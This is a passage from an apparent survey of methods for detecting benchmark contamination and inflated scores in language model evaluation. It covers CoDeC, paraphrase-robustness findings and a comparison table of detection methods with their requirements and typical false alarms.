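The third, CoDeC, shows a model one item from a dataset and measures whether this helps it predict another. The item should help less if the model has already trained on the dataset. CoDeC could roughly distinguish sources the model had trained on from ones it hadn't, but it gave nearly the same score to a dataset's training and test portions. That is a serious weakness, because developers may legitimately train on the training portion but not on the test portion.

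*Excess Separability* (2026) states that nobody should be able to tell from the text alone whether an item came from the benchmark or the comparison set. Questions written after the model's training ended don't meet this condition, since their topics and vocabulary differ, and neither do questions from another website. Only a random split meets it exactly, and a benchmark's makers could provide one by keeping a random part of the benchmark private.

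Many detection methods often miss reworded copies of benchmark items. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) found that searching training data for shared n-grams detected exact copies with an F1 of 0.925 but paraphrases with only 0.40. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested two methods that need only the model, one based on its probabilities and the other on whether it completes the original text. Both also gave much weaker signals after training on paraphrases. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that most detection methods can do little better than chance on models that reason at length before answering. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model has not trained on the benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that even a correct negative result may not hold for the model's next version, which may train on the benchmark.

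### Which method detects what?

A false alarm in this table is a warning about a score that isn't inflated, or about a feature that does no harm.

| Method | Cause of inflation it can detect | What it requires | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for duplicates | Overlap | Training and test data | Shared boilerplate or answer options |
| Newly written test set | Overlap, or tuning to the old test | Running the model, and people to write items | The new items are harder |
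| Training with and without the test items | Overlap | Training two versions of the model | The versions differ in other ways |
| Splitting by functionality, patient or project | Overlap within groups, and shortcuts tied to them | Retraining the model | The held-out groups are harder |
| Testing on a second dataset | Any | Labelled data from elsewhere | The second dataset has different labels or a different share of positives |
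| Partial-input baseline | Shortcuts | The dataset, and a model to train | The partial input contains legitimate evidence |
| Classifier that identifies the source dataset | Differences that could become shortcuts | Inputs from each source | The differences are harmless |
| Adversarial filtering | Shortcuts that weak models can learn | The dataset and several weak models | Valid items that are merely easy |
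| Label audit | Wrong labels | A random sample and careful raters | The raters use a different definition |
| Flagging labels that strong models reject | Wrong labels | Answers from many models | Strong models share a misconception |
| Rewriting that preserves behaviour or meaning | Shortcuts in names, wording or layout, and memorised text | Running the model | The rewritten items are unnatural or too long |
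| Contrast sets and HANS | Shortcuts | Running the model, and experts to write items | The edited items are harder |
| Order test | Contamination with exact copies of the file | The model's probabilities for text | The published order is not arbitrary |
| Dataset inference | Contamination | The model's probabilities, and unseen items of the same kind | The comparison items differ from the suspect ones |
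| ConStat | Any inflation that doesn't carry over to the reference benchmark | Scores of about 20 models on two benchmarks | The reference benchmark's format suits the model less well |
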